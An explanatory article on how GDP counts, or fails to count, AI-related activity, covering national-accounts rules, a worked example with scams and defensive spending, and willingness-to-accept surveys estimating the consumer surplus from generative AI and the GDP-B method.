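# Measuring whether AI makes people better off when GDP counts harmful output

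## What GDP counts and why harmful output can raise it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services produced in a country in a period, usually a quarter or a year. National statistical offices compile it from company accounts, tax records and surveys, following a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA), last updated in 2025. Newspapers treat GDP growth as the main sign of how an economy is doing, and many readers also take it as a sign of how well off the population is.

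Welfare, meaning how well off people are regardless of what they buy or sell, can move differently from GDP, and artificial intelligence (AI) can widen the gap in two ways. Many people use AI assistants without paying, and the benefit they get adds almost nothing to GDP. Other people pay for protection against AI-assisted fraud, and GDP counts those payments in full. Economists have proposed several measures to use alongside GDP, including estimates of what free services are worth to their users, accounts of spending on protection and repair, time-use records and dashboards of well-being.

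### What the accountants add up

The word "final" prevents double counting. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for AI drafting and charges a household $1,000 for a will. The two sales come to $1,100, but the household's $1,000 already covers the firm's AI bill. Accountants therefore class the drafting as an intermediate good, one that a producer uses up in making something else, and count only the $1,000. They reach the same total by adding up value added, which is each producer's sales minus its purchases from other producers: $100 for the AI company, if it bought nothing itself, and $900 for the law firm. The draft text of the United Nations' *Chapter 1*, which introduces the 2025 SNA, describes GDP as this sum, with an adjustment for taxes and subsidies on products. A third route adds up spending:

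GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

Here C is household consumption, I investment, G government consumption, X exports and M imports. The formula subtracts imports because the other terms include them even though the country did not produce them.

Investment covers things that producers use for more than a year, such as machines, buildings and software. A firm buys a server to make other things, just as it buys electricity, but the server counts as final output because it outlasts the accounting period. GDP is a gross figure, so it does not subtract the wear on the server. Net domestic product does, and the United Nations now calls it conceptually superior, though GDP remains the headline measure. The difference matters more for equipment that ages quickly, such as AI chips, than for bridges.

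GDP values everything it counts at its market price. The theoretical case for this is that, in a working market, the price reflects both what one more unit costs to make and what it is worth to the buyer. But the price doesn't show what all the units together are worth. Wolfers (2026), in *GDP Doesn't Count Love*, illustrates this with the old puzzle of water, which is cheap and keeps people alive, and diamonds, which are expensive and nearly useless. The part that price leaves out is consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its users, in money, minus what they pay for it. Someone who would pay $50 for a month of a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30, and only the $20 enters GDP. The United Nations' *Chapter 2*, on well-being, keeps surplus out of the accounts because estimating it means comparing the actual situation with a hypothetical one, where nobody observes prices.

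An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and so is not included in its price. When a factory pollutes a river, it harms people downstream. That harm may not appear in the national accounts at all, or it may appear as extra spending on doctors, which adds to GDP.

GDP excludes transfers, such as gifts and thefts, because money changes hands without anything being produced. Illegal activity can count towards GDP if both parties agree to the exchange. Eurostat's *Handbook on the compilation of statistics on illegal economic activities* gives this as the reason European Union countries have included the drug trade and illegal prostitution since 2014. The IMF, in rules drafted jointly with the SNA, defines a transaction between two parties as an interaction "by mutual agreement", and a United Nations advisory group of national accountants agreed that theft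 does not qualify. Under United Nations guidance, a theft large enough to distort the figures is recorded outside GDP, in a separate table of changes in assets.

GDP also excludes unpaid housework. Wolfers's grandmother cooked every meal and sewed the family's clothes, and none of it counted, but GDP does count what his own family spends on meals, clothes and childcare. Part of what looks like twentieth-century growth was this shift of work from the home to the market. The United Nations leaves unpaid housework out for practical reasons. Large estimated values would obscure the market flows that policymakers need to see, and if cooking for one's family counted as production, everyone who did it would be self-employed and unemployment would be nearly impossible by definition. AI can move work back into the home. GDP counts the $80 a person pays a translator for a letter as spending on a final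 service, but it doesn't count the translation if the person does it at home with a free AI assistant.

The people who built these rules did not present the total as a measure of welfare. Simon Kuznets, the economist who compiled the first official estimates of US national income, told the Senate in 1934 that a nation's welfare can scarcely be inferred from such a figure, because it doesn't show who gets the income or how unpleasant it was to earn. Later that decade he wanted a version that subtracted spending he thought did people a disservice, including armaments, most advertising and much financial speculation. Unlike adding up prices, his version required someone to decide which purchases were bad, and official accountants did not adopt it.

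The modern SNA "makes no claim" that growth in real GDP is an appropriate measure of welfare. The United Nations gives the example of a severe winter combined with an influenza epidemic. People buy more heating and medicine, so GDP rises, but they may well feel worse off than the year before. Such purchases are defensive expenditure, which is spending that only prevents or repairs a harm and adds no new benefit. The United Nations also notes, though critics of GDP tend to skip this, that given the winter, people are better off with the heating than without it. GDP is therefore right to include the heating, but it doesn't subtract the harm the winter caused.

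### AI activities, one at a time

When a household buys a chatbot subscription, its price counts in GDP as consumption. If the provider is foreign, the payment is an import and the output counts in the provider's country. When a firm buys the same subscription by the month, it is an intermediate input, and its cost is subtracted from the firm's output when GDP is calculated. However, the draft of the United Nations' *Chapter 22*, on digitalisation, treats a software licence as an asset of the firm that holds it if the licence lasts more than a year, or lasts one year and renews automatically, so the firm's payment counts in GDP as investment.

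A free chatbot has a price of zero, so accountants record no consumption of it. The United Nations argues that the supplier's output is still fully counted, because free versions exist to sell paid ones and the price of the paid ones covers the cost of both. This holds if the company breaks even. If investors fund the free version, no sale covers its computing, which counts as an intermediate cost, so the company's measured value added falls as it gives more away.

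An advertising-funded feed enters GDP indirectly, through the prices of the products it advertises. When a shoe company buys advertising from the platform, the advertising counts as an intermediate good, and the company recovers its cost in the price of the shoes that households buy. GDP therefore includes the cost of the feed but not its value to the person scrolling or its effect on them. A feed that people loved would add the same amount to GDP as one they could not put down and regretted, if both earned the same advertising revenue.

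GDP counts a data centre as investment. It includes the value of the building and chips, minus imports, in the quarter they are installed. The full value counts before the data centre is used, and it is the same whether the chips later run a tutoring service or a spam operation. The electricity they use is an intermediate good.

The effect of security software on GDP depends on who buys it. A household that pays $40 for a program to block AI-written phishing messages adds $40 to GDP. A firm that pays $40 a month for the same program adds nothing, because the purchase is subtracted from the firm's own value added (unless the licence is long enough to be an asset). Shifting the burden of protection from banks to their customers would therefore raise GDP even if there were no more fraud and no more programs in use.

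A criminal might use a few seconds of someone's recorded speech to clone their voice, then call that person's mother and ask for $3,000 in bail money. She sends it willingly but under false pretences, so whether to class the payment as theft is debatable. GDP excludes the $3,000 either way, because nobody produced anything in exchange for it. Only the criminal's subscription to the cloning tool can count toward GDP, and it looks to a statistician like any other software sale.

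### An invented month

In a hypothetical town, 500 people use a free AI assistant in a given month, and each values it at $20. Scammers use cloned voices to take $3,000 from residents, and households spend $4,000 on services that screen their calls. Job applicants spend $2,000 on AI tools that polish their applications. Because they all buy these tools, the same people get the same jobs as they would have without them.

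| Item | In the accounts | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Free assistant (500 × $20) | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Scams | $0 | −$3,000 for victims, +$3,000 for thieves |
| Call screening | $4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Applicants' tools | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | +$4,000 |

The accounts show $6,000 of output, all from the two items that left nobody better off than before the technology arrived, and none from the item that people liked. The net gain is about $4,000 if the thieves' $3,000 counts the same as anyone else's money. Many people would not count it at all, which would make the gain about $1,000. Accounting can't settle which figure is right because the choice is a moral one.

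Recorded output is more misleading about the direction of change than about levels. If the scams and the screening both double while everything else stays the same, recorded output rises from $6,000 to $10,000, but the net gain falls from $4,000 to zero. If the thieves' takings are given no weight, the result is a loss of $6,000.

The arithmetic leaves out the cost of running the assistant and any distress among the victims. It also assumes that the labour and computing behind the $6,000 had other uses worth about as much. This affects the change in GDP too.

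### Extra production or displaced purchases

Residents spent $6,000 on screening and application tools, but GDP may not have risen by that amount. If they paid by eating out less, restaurants lose $6,000 of sales and GDP stays the same, but it now includes less of what people want, because residents gave up dinners for a quiet phone they used to have for free. If they worked extra hours to pay, and the screening company hired more staff, the harm raises GDP by up to $6,000 and residents lose free time. If the screening company hires people who would otherwise have been unemployed, the town gives up less than $6,000, and the net gain in the table is too low.

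Adding up spending on fraud protection or rival application tools gives the total spent but shows little about its effect on growth, because that effect depends on how much spare capacity the economy has. An economy with spare capacity tends to produce the extra output, while one near full capacity has to produce less of something else.

The American data-centre boom of 2026 is a large real example of both effects, though the spending is ordinary investment and need not be considered harmful. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that US GDP growth was revised up from a first estimate of 3.4% to an annual rate of 4.3%, reflecting the AI build-out, software investment and consumer spending. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, business investment grew at a 12.7% rate, computers and related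 equipment at 37.4% and software at 9.6%.

Only some of this was additional US production. An imported chip adds its price to investment and subtracts the same amount through imports, so its net effect on GDP is zero. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), therefore judged the net contribution of AI investment "more modest" than the spending suggests, and attributed the quarter's improvement on the previous one mainly to inventories. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate, which Rainey attributes to data centres crowding out home building. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, makes the same case for other construction, noting that businesses in several parts of the country could not find building workers and that investment in structures other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025.

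Baker's evidence does not isolate AI as the cause. Interest rates had also risen and, as he notes, the deportation of many workers had reduced the construction workforce. But the pattern matches what displacement would look like. The 4.3% growth rate is a net figure, so it already reflects the houses that were not built.

### How much AI the figures catch

Almost all of this comes from building AI. Its use is much harder to find in GDP. In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada try to measure the whole sector directly. They start from the electricity that US data centres draw, work out how many hours of each type of chip it could run, and multiply by the going rental price per chip-hour. They estimate spending on AI computing at $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. The amount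 of computing grew faster than spending, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more per dollar.

They next adjust for quality. For inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests, they track the lowest price per token (a fragment of a word) among models at a fixed level of benchmark performance. That price fell about 97% a year, but answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell 94% a year, a sixteen-fold drop. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by two-thirds each year. After both adjustments, US AI production grew by more than 2,000% in each of 2024 and 2025.

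One estimate of "AI GDP" treats all the data centres and laboratories as if they stood on an island that bought its power and labour from the mainland and sold it answers. The island's GDP in 2025 was about $250 billion at current prices, close to the revenue of US scheduled airlines.

AI output can grow twenty-fold a year and barely show in GDP, partly because firms buy much of it as an intermediate good and partly because of how statisticians adjust for prices. Headline growth figures refer to real GDP, which statisticians calculate by dividing spending by a price index so that inflation isn't counted as output. If households spend $100 on AI in each of two years, current-price GDP includes $100 both times, but real output in the second year depends on the index. It is $133 with an index that falls 25%, which is near the largest fall that statistical agencies normally accept for fast-changing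 technology, and about $1,600 with Korinek and McKelvey's index.

Technologies that become very cheap tend to shrink as a share of GDP. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that buying an hour of good reading light took three hours of work in the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now about 2% of UK GDP and printing 0.5%, though a modern economy could not do without either.

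Where AI is an input, even a perfect price index would mostly move measured output from the firm that buys the AI to the company that sells it, and the national total would change only as the buyer's own products improved. Korinek and McKelvey put an upper bound on the effect by assuming that every quality gain passes straight into final output. Under that assumption, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They say that the step from AI output to final output is poorly understood, and they do not claim that mismeasurement of AI is large enough today to change the headline figure materially. They are concerned about a future in which AI replaces labour and its gains no longer depend on human work.

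They acknowledge serious limitations. They assume that computing is split evenly between training and inference, because nobody outside the companies knows the actual division. Benchmark scores may be a poor measure of economic value, and people often use powerful models for trivial jobs. Because they measure computing rather than sales, their total includes free assistants, which is an advantage over GDP. But it also includes the scammer's calls and the applicants' competing cover letters, with the same sixteen-fold yearly gain. Correcting the price of AI therefore raises measured output without separating what helps people from what does not.

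Korinek and McKelvey also write that traditional GDP accurately reflects how quickly people experience improvements in economic welfare. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier observation that the consumer surplus from AI is probably much larger than its recorded revenue. The United Nations claims much less for GDP than they do.

The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) keeps the theoretical framework of the 2008 edition and adds guidance on digitalisation. Its largest change for AI companies is that data a producer uses for more than a year counts as a fixed asset, usually valued at what it cost to collect and organise. Under the 2008 rules, as Singh (2025) summarises them, a database was an asset but the information in it was not. Spending on gathering information about users can therefore count as investment and raise GDP, whether or not the users welcome it.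 In the draft of the digitalisation chapter, users' consent to the collection does not count as production, and any payment they get for it is recorded as a kind of rent.

The United Nations now treats AI as a special type of software. It wants countries to report AI under "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages a separate line for the AI part, which would let statisticians see investment in models for the first time. When a model improves through use, statisticians record no new investment, though they may assume a longer life for the asset. AI services sold by the request are harder to see in the accounts. After a consultation respondent pointed out that the chapter did not mention them, the United Nations drafters proposed naming them among cloud computing services, which mostly go into intermediate consumption.

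The main accounts value free services at zero. Countries may also compile an extended account that estimates what households consume from platforms funded by advertising and data. On defensive spending, the United Nations only remarks, in its discussion of the severe winter, that different boundaries might support better measures of well-being.

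## Consumer surplus: what AI tools are worth to their users

Nobody buys a free chatbot, so economists can't work out its value from sales. Instead they ask users how much money they would want to go without it. The most widely quoted estimate for AI, from *What is Generative AI Worth* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), is that AI tools gave American users $172 billion a year of consumer surplus as of March 2026, none of which enters GDP. That total depends heavily on how one treats a few dozen respondents who turned down the largest offer to give up the tools.

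### One offer to each person

Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed answers from 1,491 American adults in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, all of whom had used generative AI at least once or twice. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each person to answer yes or no to whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for a month starting the next morning in exchange for one stated sum. In 2026 the software picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

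One answer shows only whether AI is worth more or less than the offer to that person. But chance decided who saw which offer, so the seven groups should be alike, and the share refusing each sum traces out a demand curve. The researchers smooth the answers with a logit curve, a standard formula for yes-or-no choices. It can be written as:

Share who keep AI at an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^b)

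Here m is the median valuation, the offer that half of users would accept. The slope b measures how quickly the share who accept increases as the offer rises.

The researchers calculate the mean valuation as the area under this curve from $0 to $500. Suppose one user values AI at $10 a month and another at $30. Both refuse offers below $10, and only one refuses offers between $10 and $30, so the area is $10 plus half of $20, or $20, which is the average of the two valuations. Because the calculation stops at $500, someone who would refuse $5,000 is counted as valuing AI at $500.

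They then multiply the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. They take the number of users from a separate adoption survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, applied to the population aged 18 to 64, so the total leaves out older users.

### Why the question is about accepting money

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they have. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use WTA because their respondents already have AI tools, and the aim is to measure what they would lose without them.

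The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth*, a web page that tracks the estimates, explains that WTA is also net of price. The chatbot user from the previous section, who values a $20 subscription at $50, loses $50 by giving it up but saves $20, so an offer of $30, the same as the surplus, is enough. A free user saves nothing, so WTA equals the full value. Subscribers who have already paid for the month, or whose employer pays, also save nothing by stopping, so their WTA is not net of price. The resulting error is small, adding at most about $8 to the average, because about a quarter of the 2026 respondents had a paid plan and most plans cost $30 a month or less.

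A well-known drawback of WTA is that people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for, and they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. In *What AI is actually worth*, a sceptical blogger cites a 2002 review that put the average ratio between the two amounts at about seven to one. Dividing the 2026 mean by seven gives roughly $17 a month and a national total of about $24 billion.

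That division gives a different measure, though. WTP is what people would pay if AI companies started charging everyone, and WTA is what would compensate them if AI tools disappeared. A government that wants to know how much better off people are with AI than without it could defend using either, depending on whether it starts from the world with AI or the world without it. The average of seven also comes from many kinds of goods, and it may not apply to AI, since nobody in the Stanford surveys gave a WTP for AI to check it against.

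### What the surveys found

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from applying the higher valuation to the original users and about $19 billion from adding new users at the original valuation. The rest comes from applying the increase in valuation to the new users.

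The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in the table but as $2.27 twice in the text. The text also describes the rise to 2026 as roughly fivefold, which is consistent with $2.27. From $3.39, the rise is a little over threefold. The discrepancy doesn't affect the totals because they use the mean.

How often people use AI is the best predictor of what they say it is worth. The median value is $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users, holding other characteristics constant. Using AI for work adds $9.10, being male adds $9.40, and having a paid subscription adds only $2.90. College education makes no clear difference, and neither does using AI for writing, although more than half of respondents use it for that.

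The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 survey puts total consumer surplus at $183 billion, 58% above the year before. Individual valuations fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users. At the March valuation, a total of $183 billion implies about 122 million users, and the lower July valuation implies more. The sceptical blogger had argued that if valuations flattened or fell in the next survey, some of the earlier growth had been due to novelty. One small dip over four months is weak evidence for that, but it does not support the idea that each user gains steadily more as models improve.

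An earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024 still circulates. It comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, which multiplies 82 million users by $98 a month for 12 months. The 2026 paper uses the same $98 for July 2025, so its estimate of $116 billion is higher only because it counts more users. The $98 may be too high for 2024. In a smaller sample of 502 people from December 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median of $0.52 and concluded that valuations in that period were minimal.

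### How the $500 limit sets the total

The mean in March 2026 was eleven times the median. The median describes the typical user, who by this evidence would give up AI for a month for the price of a cheap lunch. The total has to be calculated from the mean, which gives $172 billion. The sceptical blogger distrusts this figure because valuing every user at the median would give about $16 billion, but that method leaves out most of the value to the users who value AI most. If nine people value a tool at $1 each and a tenth values it at $500, taking it away costs the group $509, while multiplying the median by ten gives only $10.

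The data do not determine the mean precisely because the curve is very flat. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the only curve of this type with a median of $11.48 and an area of $124.50 up to $500 has a slope b of about 0.4, so doubling the offer cuts the odds that a person keeps AI by only about a quarter. The paper does not report the slope, but this estimate is consistent with its appendix. In the simplest version of the model, multiplying the offer by about 2.7 raises the probability of accepting by 8.7 percentage points on average, and a curve with a slope of 0.41 gives 8.5 points.

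A logit curve in the logarithm of price (statisticians call the resulting distribution log-logistic) has no finite mean if its slope is 1 or less. The share of people who refuse falls so slowly that each doubling of the limit adds more area than the one before, without end. The average is therefore whatever the chosen limit makes it. With the slope and median held fixed, the same calculation gives:

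| Highest valuation counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 (as published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The last row is probably too high, because the curve implies that about 17% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% of respondents did. Anyone who accepts $500 would also accept $1,000, so counting valuations between the two can add at most 12% of $500, or $60 a month per user, and the total could be at most about $255 billion. Even so, moving the limit within a reasonable range changes the total more than any growth between surveys has.

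Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the limit conservative because a higher one would only raise the estimate. This is right if the refusals are genuine. About 270 people saw each offer in 2026, so the 12% who refused $500 are about 33 people. Some may use AI for hours a day and value it at more than $500. Others may have disbelieved the offer, disliked the question or clicked carelessly, and a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish the two groups. Every 1% of respondents who would refuse any offer adds $5 to the mean and about $7 billion to the national total.

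The upper limit on valuations may also have changed between the surveys. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of slides by Collis, lists the answers behind the $98 mean: 55.9% of users kept AI when offered $1 to give it up, 42.1% at $20 and 12.2% at $400, the highest offer shown. Joining all seven points on the slides with straight lines gives an area of $98 under the curve up to $400. If the 2025 mean was calculated this way, it is not directly comparable with the 2026 mean, which includes valuations up to $500. The range from $400 to $500 adds at least $12 to the 2026 mean, since 12% of users refused even $500. If both means stopped at $400, the increase would be from $98 to no more than $112.50, or at most 15% instead of the published 27%. This is an inference from matching numbers. The slides date the survey to the end of 2024, while the paper dates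 it to July 2025 and describes only offers up to $500.

### Answers with no money at stake

People in the Stanford surveys didn't have to give up AI or receive the sum they were offered. Hypothetical answers can differ from real ones, so economists try to use incentive-compatible designs, in which answering truthfully is in people's own interest.

Collis and Brynjolfsson had used such a design for Facebook, and *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), an economics blog post, quotes the procedure. Participants chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for a stated payment, knowing that the researchers would carry out the choice of one person in every 200. The researchers monitored the selected people's online status for 30 days and paid those who had agreed to stop only if they stayed away. Collis reports that these valuations were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones. If AI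 users behave similarly, the $172 billion estimate is far too low.

Another experiment found a bias in the opposite direction. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users* (2022) measured how much money people would want in exchange for using a slower device. For a 10% slowdown, hypothetical answers averaged $11.32 a day, while people with real money at stake wanted $2.27. Hypothetical answers can therefore be too high or too low, and the direction of the bias for AI is unknown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the bias is probably similar in each survey, which makes the change over time more reliable than the level. That is reasonable if the surveys were otherwise the same, but the limit may have changed between them, which weakens the argument.

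*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment that used real payments for giving up AI. Researchers recruited 2,895 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop using AI assistants for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked the assistants and recorded violations, for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. Because these people accepted $40 a week, or about $173 a month, access was worth at most that much to them. This fits the Stanford curve, on which about three-quarters of all users would accept that sum. But everyone in the experiment had agreed to the same price, so it can't show how many people would have accepted $5 a week or demanded $100.

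Researchers can also give WTP answers real consequences. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, and the researchers then drew one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing it got access at that cost, and anyone who bid less got nothing. A bid affects whether people buy but not the price, so they gain nothing by bidding less than the subscription is worth to them. Such a bid measures the value of one assistant to someone who can still use the free ones, which should be much less than the value of having any AI at all.

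### Who answered, and what they were valuing

People who take online surveys may use AI more than the public does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they survey only AI users and take the number of users from elsewhere. This corrects for how many people use AI but not for how much they use it, and the amount of use affects valuations most.

Evidence from payments suggests that online panels contain unusually committed users. In the 2026 sample, 25.5% had a paid subscription, including those whose employer paid. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used credit and debit card records and found that 2.9% of US consumers paid for at least one of four major providers in April 2026, which is about 5% of users if 56% of adults use AI. Card records miss plans that employers buy, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because in another survey, *Platform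 Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 32% of ChatGPT users paid, and four in five of those paid with their own money. The card data are also selective, since the main analysis keeps only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions (Nordqvist 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

Oversampling subscribers matters little by itself, because a subscription adds only $2.90 to the median valuation. Oversampling regular users matters more, and 44% of the sample described themselves as regular users. The sample could also bias the valuation downward, since people who answer surveys for small payments may accept small payments more readily than others.

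Almost half of the respondents use AI for work, and the sceptical blogger is partly right to argue that the value of this use belongs to business output. If an employee refuses $100 to give up AI because her reports would be worse, some of the benefit goes to her employer and shows up in GDP through what the firm sells. Adding her $100 to GDP would then count that benefit twice. If AI lets her finish work two hours earlier, the gain is hers and GDP doesn't count it. The survey question covers both cases, so subtracting all work use would remove the real gain along with the double counting.

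British data show that even personal spending on AI is related to people's jobs. The University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026) reports that about one in twenty UK adults pays for AI. Among office-based workers such as academics and IT staff, 16% pay, compared with 2.5% of nurses and midwives. These figures cover spending rather than surplus, and exclude free use and licences that employers buy directly.

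The Stanford surveys cover only the United States. The nearest international evidence comes from Collis and colleagues, who valued ten digital goods at $2.5 trillion across a group of countries, from $13 billion in Romania to $1.29 trillion in the United States. Valuations rose less than proportionally with national income, so these goods were worth more relative to income in poorer countries. If free AI tools follow the same pattern, measuring their value in dollars would understate how much they matter to people with little money.

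Substitution is a weaker reason to cut the estimate than it looks. The blogger would cut it by about half because respondents use 2.6 AI products on average and could fall back on search engines and colleagues. But the question was about giving up all AI tools at once, which rules out moving from ChatGPT to Gemini. Search engines and colleagues would still be there, and respondents who think about them will already ask for less. Substitution would inflate the total if researchers valued each chatbot separately and added the results. Egan and colleagues find that consumers care much less about which provider they use than about having AI, and increasingly treat the services as interchangeable, so most people would lose little if any one of them disappeared.

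The blogger estimates $25 billion a year, with a range of $5 billion to $60 billion. His four discounts overlap, since the reluctance that makes WTA higher than WTP may also explain some of the very high answers that pull the mean above the median. Dividing by seven alone gives him almost the same figure, so the other three discounts have no visible effect on it.

### Surplus compared with AI companies' revenue

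Collis and Brynjolfsson compare the $97 billion for 2024 with about $7 billion of US revenue from the generative AI products of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Collis concludes that about 93% of the gains went to consumers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with a forecast by the research firm Gartner of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. Both papers cite the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the innovators behind the big technologies of the decades after 1950 kept only about 3% of what those technologies were worth to society.

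The comparison with Nordhaus is loose because he measured innovators' profits, while the 7% of the gains that Collis assigns to companies is based on revenue, which also has to cover computing and staff. The 7% therefore overstates what companies keep. If a company loses money on its chatbots, consumers get more than the whole net gain, and investors make up the difference.

Revenue has also grown quickly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion at the end of February 2026, with 66% of it from ChatGPT. That is about $16.5 billion from one product, more than the forecast for the four companies together in 2025. It is still about a tenth of the $172 billion surplus, even though the revenue is worldwide and the surplus is American, but it already matches the $16 billion total that the median gives. The blogger compares surplus with $80 billion to $100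 billion of US revenue in 2026, but most of that revenue comes from businesses, so the ratio includes what they pay for AI but not what they gain from it.

He also argues from revenue. About 900 million people used ChatGPT weekly in February 2026 and about 50 million paid, so about 94% turned down a $20 subscription to something that the average American user supposedly values at $124.50. He concludes that either the survey or OpenAI's pricing must be wrong. Both could be right, because the $20 buys only the difference between the paid version and the free one. A person who values the free chatbot at $124.50 and the upgrade at $3 would sensibly not pay.

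Egan and colleagues give a better reason, which does not rely on surveys, to expect consumers to keep most of the surplus. In the card data, nearly all subscribers choose basic plans at $30 a month or less. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's customers are still subscribed after a year, and switching rises when a new model comes out. The researchers estimate from this that consumers are highly sensitive to price, which leaves providers little room to raise it. The conclusion depends on rival models staying about equally good, and a company with a much better model could charge more.

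Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not done a full welfare analysis. They leave out the companies' profits and effects on other people, and they name digital addiction and the loss of expertise among the possible harms. A user's valuation may also depend on whether everyone else is using AI. The method also measures what AI is worth to its users regardless of what they do with it. A criminal who steals $3,000 a month from strangers with a cloned voice would refuse $500 to give up his tools, and the survey would count him among the users who benefit most.

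## GDP-B: adding free goods to growth figures

An estimate of AI's surplus in one year doesn't show how much faster the economy grew, because growth compares two years. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) worked out how to make that comparison when some goods are free and others did not exist in the earlier year. Their measure, GDP-B, adds to GDP the benefits of new and free goods, which they estimate with choice experiments. They estimate that counting Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth between 2003 and 2017.

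### A new good as a fall in price

Statisticians calculate real growth between two years from the prices and quantities of goods in each, but a new good has no price in the earlier year. In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed using its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. The good's arrival then counts as a price drop from the reservation price to the price people pay.

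Suppose nobody would pay $60 for a translation app, which then goes on sale at $20 and sells 100 copies. The keenest buyer would have paid almost $60 and so gains almost $40, while the least keen gains almost nothing. If the other buyers are spread evenly between these two, the average gain is $20 and the total is $2,000, which is half the difference between $60 and $20, multiplied by the number of copies sold.

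A free good has no price to put at the lower end. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in a late manuscript of *GDP-B*, use an estimate of what the good is worth to its users instead. For one new free good, they add this term to the change in welfare:

w × z + ½ × (w* − w) × z

Here z is the amount people use once the good exists, w is what a unit is then worth to them, and w* is the reservation price before it existed, adjusted for inflation since. The first part is the value of what people consume, and the second is the extra surplus from the good's arrival. The growth formula is:

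GDP-B = Q + [(v1 + v0)(x1 − x0) + 2wz + (w* − w)z] / [Y(1 + P)]

Q is official real GDP in the later year divided by real GDP in the earlier one, so 1.29 means 29% growth. For free goods that existed in both years, v0 and v1 are the unit values in the earlier and later year, and x0 and x1 are the amounts people used. Y is the earlier year's GDP, raised by consumer price inflation. P is the GDP price index divided by the consumer price index, which is usually close to 1. The denominator is therefore about twice GDP, which offsets the doubling of the gains in the numerator.

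A free good can have value even when one more use of it is worth nothing. Someone who already looks up as many routes as they like on a free map gets nothing from one more, but they would lose something if the map disappeared. The researchers measure that loss by willingness to accept (WTA), as the AI surveys do.

Reservation prices are hard to estimate because few people ever face them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore offer a second version, the total income method, which doesn't require these prices. It adds the WTA of all users to each year's GDP, divides the later total by the earlier one, and then divides by the growth in GDP prices. They prove that the result is close to the growth figure a statistical office would get from reservation prices, provided the reservation price is about twice the average value per unit.

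Under the total income method, total income doesn't change when a company starts charging for a free product and people consume the same things as before. If a chatbot worth $50 a month to each user goes from free to $20 a month, monthly GDP rises by $20 per user and each user's surplus falls by $20. This is the right result, because nobody has more or less of anything.

### What Facebook added

The Facebook experiment with real payments covered 2,885 American users in 2016 and 2017. Each saw one of twelve offers, between $1 and $1,000, to give up Facebook for a month. The median user would do so for $42.17 (95% confidence interval $32.53 to $54.47). Multiplying by 12 gives $506 a year, though in hypothetical surveys people wanted only about ten times as much for a year as for a month.

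With 202 million users, Facebook was worth $102 billion in 2017 and nothing in 2003, before it existed. Total income therefore grew from $11.51 trillion to $19.49 trillion, or 29.50% after inflation, compared with 28.82% for official GDP. The difference is 0.68 points over 14 years, or about 0.05 points a year.

The 0.11 figure comes from the formula that uses a reservation price. To estimate that price, the researchers fitted a straight line to the share of people who kept Facebook at each offer and extended it to the price at which nobody would keep it. They left out the $1 and $1,000 offers because a few careless answers at the extremes would move the line a long way.

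| Method | Reservation price, per year in 2003 dollars | Average yearly growth, 2003–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Official GDP | none | 1.83% |
| Total income | none | 1.87% |
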